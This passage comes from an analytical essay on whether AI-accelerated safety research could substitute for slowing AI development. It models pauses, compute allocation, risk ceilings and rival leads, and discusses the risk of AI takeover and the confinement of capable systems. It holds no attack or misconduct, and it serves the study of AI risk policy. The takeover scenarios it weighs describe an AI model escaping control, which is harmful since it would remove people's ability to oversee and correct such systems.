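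Such an experiment could borrow the method of Kirgis and colleagues and use questions from unpublished projects. The organizers would choose projects from both fields that would take people about the same time, including some with automatic scores and some without. They would randomly assign each project to a team with AI or a team without it. They would then time each project until reviewers who didn't know which teams had used AI judged the result good enough. Without this review, a field in which AI quickly produced many useless papers would seem to be moving fast.

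Both fields would need equally demanding standards. A capability method might have to improve a larger model than the one its inventors used. A safety method might have to do the same and also withstand another team's attempt to break it. If AI cut capability projects from 40 days to 10 and safety projects from 40 days to 16, the speed-ups would be 4 and 2.5, and the relative speed would be 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Some teams would never reach the standard, so the organizers would also have to compare how many had succeeded by each date.

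Including projects with and without automatic scores would test Lermen's explanation. Suppose AI made scored projects five times as fast and unscored projects 1.5 times as fast in both fields. If scored projects took up 80 percent of the time in capability research without AI, but only 40 percent in safety research, AI would make capability research 3.4 times as fast overall and safety research 2.1 times as fast, for a relative speed of 0.61. Safety researchers could then narrow the gap by developing better scores. If safety projects sped up less than capability projects even when both had scores, the gap would have another cause.

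The experiment would need roughly 80 projects in each of the four groups, more than 300 in all, to tell a relative speed of 0.7 from equal speed, if projects of the same kind typically differ in duration by a factor of about two. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, partly because experts need days to grade each paper. An experiment with projects that last weeks would also reveal little about chains of research that last years.

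Companies could collect weaker evidence immediately. Anthropic could publish its index separately for safety work, since it already separates the compute. Other companies could ask each research team how much time AI saves on the same list of tasks. But such surveys can be unreliable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also warned that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. If safety and capability staff exaggerated by the same factor, the error would cancel in the ratio of their estimates. However, safety researchers who can't easily tell whether their work succeeded may also misjudge how much AI has helped.

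## Whether bought research time can replace a slowdown

If AI speeds up safety research and capability research equally, developers will know no more about safety when a given model arrives than they would have without the speedup. To know more, they have to speed up safety research more than capability research, or hold capability back while safety research catches up.

### Spending a lead on alignment research

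A cautious group of AI developers could try to stay ahead of its rivals until its AI systems were productive researchers, and stop advancing capability once further progress carried a significant risk of an AI takeover. It would then use its lead, the time its rivals need to catch up, for alignment research.

Suppose each copy of the group's model writes 50 tokens a second, and a team of ten copies needs ten tokens from each to get as much done as a person does in a second. The team works five times as fast as a person, and for 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of research in a month. A six-month lead would provide seven and a half years of research, and the 25-year chain in Soares's example would take 20 months. If the group's chips can produce 20 million tokens a second, the group can run 40,000 such teams at once.

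The token figures are guesses, and the calculation counts only thinking time. With experiments and human review included, the mixed project described earlier ran 4.7 times as fast. At that speed, a six-month lead provides a little over two years of research, and the 25-year chain takes more than five years.

The plan works only if several other things go right:

- AI systems become useful for alignment research before they become able to take over.
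- The group recognizes when to stop. It needs good evidence that its models are safe to use, which is harder to get than safe models.
- Nobody steals the models. A theft would wipe out the whole lead and help less careful developers build dangerous AI sooner.
- The group can pay for its work without giving away its methods, although selling access to a model tends to reveal something about how it was built.
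- Its leaders do stop, and give up a commercial advantage at the moment when it is largest.
- People can check the results before the lead runs out.

An alignment method only has to work for a generation of models that can help align the next, not for every future system. The method can also be labor-intensive, since a group with a lead could have people inspect far more of a model's work than a company in a close race could. Human researchers can prepare before the pause by breaking alignment into well-defined problems.

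But this plan still includes a slowdown. Fast AI researchers let a short pause achieve what would otherwise take a long one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarizes it, slower capability gains could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two, and today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In Gan's hazard model, extending the one-year pause described earlier to two years would lower the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 18 percent. But a developer that paused alone for two years would probably lose its lead, so the second year depends on rivals slowing down too.

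### The least time that learning takes

Gan also calculates how long safety research would take if a company used all its compute for it. In his scenario, a regulator sets a risk ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the total hazard from three leading companies, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The companies therefore need a stock of safety knowledge of at least ln 57 = 4.05, enough to halve the hazard almost six times.

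Knowledge grows by 0.086 a month at the usual safety share, and only 2.74 times as fast if safety research gets all the compute, so the minimum time is

4.05 / (0.086 × 2.74) = 17.2 months.

Companies cannot avoid this minimum by rearranging their pauses. They can do some of the learning while capability advances, but capability research then takes part of the compute, which slows the learning.

Even this much compute helps little because only half of the learning uses dedicated compute, and that half rises with the square root of the safety share. Automation might weaken the square-root assumption, because a fixed number of people soon run out of good uses for extra chips, whereas an automated laboratory can use them to run more researchers. If the half of learning that uses compute rose in direct proportion to it, the minimum would fall from 17.2 to 4.5 months, though a long chain of dependent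 steps would raise it again.

Better AI researchers would help in either case. If they learned twice as much from the same compute, the minimum would halve to 8.6 months.

In the version of Gan's model where learning also responds to growth in the company's total compute, his formula gives a minimum of about 12.5 months with the same ceiling and hazards.

Compute-scaled learning also changes which policies work best. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in both versions, and the table shows how far each policy lowers it. The last policy causes no delay, while each of the others delays development by up to a year.

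| Policy | Baseline (percentage points) | Learning grows with compute (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 58.6 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 | 73.7 |
| Capability research limited to older models | 6.8 | 36.0 |
| Extra safety compute taken from customers | 29.1 | 43.7 |

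The risk ceiling slows a company only when the hazard reaches the limit, which happens late in the takeoff period. In the baseline, it is one of the weakest policies, because the company learns no more in a late month of research than in an early one and is using more dangerous models by then. If learning grows with compute, the ceiling becomes the strongest policy, because the late months are the most productive. When safety research is half as productive as in the baseline, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, because the company operates dangerous models for longer and learns little.

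### Pausing early or late

The hazard saved by one more month of pause is approximately

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model in use during the pause. At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. Later, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model is more dangerous. From month 15.9 of the 18, a pause does more harm than good.

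An early pause therefore looks better, but waiting could be better if more capable models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge gained from weak models doesn't apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research compute to safety, so that it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual.

| Safety yield over the takeoff period | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Probability if the pause starts at once | Probability with the best start |
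|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Waiting makes a significant difference only when more capable models make research more productive and knowledge gained early also fades. Even then, the gain is about three percentage points. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the gain doubles to about six points and the best time to start moves to month 26.

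None of these pauses keeps the hazard below the scenario's risk ceiling, because the company goes back to its usual 5 percent safety share afterward. In the last case in the table, a pause at the start would have to last 35.5 months to keep the hazard below the ceiling.

A pause can change the risk even if safety research achieves nothing during it. The company's compute keeps growing while it waits, so it moves through the later, more dangerous levels of capability faster when it resumes. Through this effect alone, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a pause from month 15 would raise it by 7.7 points because the model in use is already dangerous by then. The early benefit could disappear if rapid catch-up makes each step riskier.

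There is also an argument for saving a lead until after the period this model covers. AI systems at about human level would find it hard to gain power of their own or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time AI is vastly more capable than people, earlier systems may have worked out general methods for aligning such systems. Safety might therefore require the most effort in between, when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent.

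Capability research may also be most likely to run far ahead of alignment research in this middle period. Before then, people still do enough of the work to keep both fields near human speed. Later, AI may be good at every kind of research, and progress in each field will depend mainly on how much compute it gets. In between, AI might have automated capability research but not the philosophical judgment that alignment may need, though the opposite is also possible. Nobody can yet say when safety demands will peak, but if they peak after AI surpasses top human experts, Gan's takeoff period ends too soon to include the peak. By then, a developer that used up its lead at the start would have only the knowledge it gained, much of which might no longer apply.

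### Moving fast and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing for a different reason. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that advanced AI might be able to prevent. Under many of his assumptions, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

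He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left to live on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

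which holds for any risk below 97 percent.

If people can wait, the answer depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. In each year of waiting, the average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile only as long as each year raises the chance of a successful launch by more than that. The next table applies this to Bostrom's life expectancies, with an invented starting risk of 50 percent.

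| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves little when it is very slow. The longest delays come at intermediate rates, when progress takes years but is still worth waiting for.

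Gan's hazard model behaves similarly, although it counts only catastrophes, not deaths from other causes. The next table applies the formula for the value of a pause to the first month of the takeoff period, with capability research at its usual speed.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the baseline | Cumulative hazard saved by the first month of pause |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.081 |
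| One half | 0.116 |
| Baseline | 0.117 |
| Twice | 0.063 |
| Three times | 0.029 |

When safety research is three times as productive, each month of it produces more knowledge, but there is much less hazard left for that knowledge to reduce. Automated safety research can therefore weaken the case for a long pause, as long as it doesn't also speed up capability research.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on whose interests count. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for a small reduction in risk, since far more lives would be lost in a catastrophe than during the wait. Even if only people alive today count, valuing years lived soon over years lived centuries from now usually favors waiting longer. He also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

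His pause comes between building a system and fully deploying it, two stages that Gan's model doesn't distinguish. If a company could confine its most capable system to closely supervised research, the state hazard during a late pause would be lower and waiting would look better. But confinement is hardest to ensure when the system is very capable.

### More safety research without a delay

A company can also do more safety research without delaying any model if it diverts compute from serving customers. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan finds that this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the baseline. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service.

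The result depends on doing the research early. With the same loss to customers, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the probability only to 58 percent. To reach 51 percent, the company starts by putting more than a third of its compute into safety and cuts the share in stages, returning to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its final level. Early on, the company has less compute and weaker models, so customers lose less when it takes compute from them. Knowledge gained early also protects against nearly all the later hazard, if it carries over to stronger models.

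By comparison, the year-long pause that moved capability research compute to safety lowered the probability to 15 percent. Taking more from customers doesn't match this, since the probability is still 30 percent even when they give up 69 percent of their services during the takeoff period. However, the pause makes customers wait a year longer for every better model.

A middle course is to take some of the compute from capability research. In the baseline, this leaves customers worse off than taking compute from them directly, because it delays both better models and the compute freed when capability research finishes. The reverse is true if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's compute, because losing one percentage point then slows the research less. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other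 than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research could still be below 64 percent.

If safety research became productive enough, it could remove the need for any of these measures. Gan's equations imply that a company at full speed with the usual 5 percent safety share would stay under the risk ceiling throughout only if its safety research were about three times as productive as in the baseline. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 11 percent. In the model, automated research could therefore replace a slowdown only if it produced this increase without speeding up capability research, and no AI company has reported anything close to that.

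### What a rival does to the time available

How long the leader can slow down depends on how quickly rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan represents this limit as a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline applies to every level because a rival could overtake the leader before the final model arrives.

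With 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of delay, the leader has 30 months to learn. The minimum learning time of 17.2 months fits within that only if safety research is at least 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as in the baseline.

A workable plan needs somewhat more, since the company must also develop its models. In the plan Gan examines, the company first devotes all its compute to safety research for the full length of its lead, then develops its models at the original pace. After a year, its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety. At baseline productivity, this leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years.

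The next table shows how productive safety research must be, relative to the baseline, when the lead is shorter. Gan gives the 12-month figures, and the others follow from his equations.

| Lead over the rival | Minimum productivity for any plan | Productivity at which Gan's plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| None | 0.95 | 1.47 |

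With a lead of four months, the plan no longer works at baseline productivity. More productive safety research can make up for a shorter lead, but the productivity required rises quickly as the lead shrinks. A regulator that insisted on the risk ceiling when safety research was weak would soon run out of time. In another of Gan's simulations, the company slows down only as much as the ceiling requires. The company then needs 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as in the baseline, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

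The rival in this model never reacts. A real rival could buy more chips, steal the leader's models or use AI researchers of its own. If AI doubled the speed of capability research for both sides, the 30 months available for learning would shrink to 15, and safety research would have to become twice as productive for the leader to make the same progress. The strongest reason to doubt that bought research time could replace an agreement to slow down is that the technology that speeds up the leader's safety research may also shorten its lead.

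The leader's safety knowledge reduces the danger from a rival's models only if the rival uses it. A leader that finds a good alignment method therefore has a reason to share it, as long as the method doesn't also make the rival's models more capable. Automated research could also help by producing convincing demonstrations of danger. These might persuade rivals or governments to agree to a slowdown, which would give everyone more time than a single developer's lead would.
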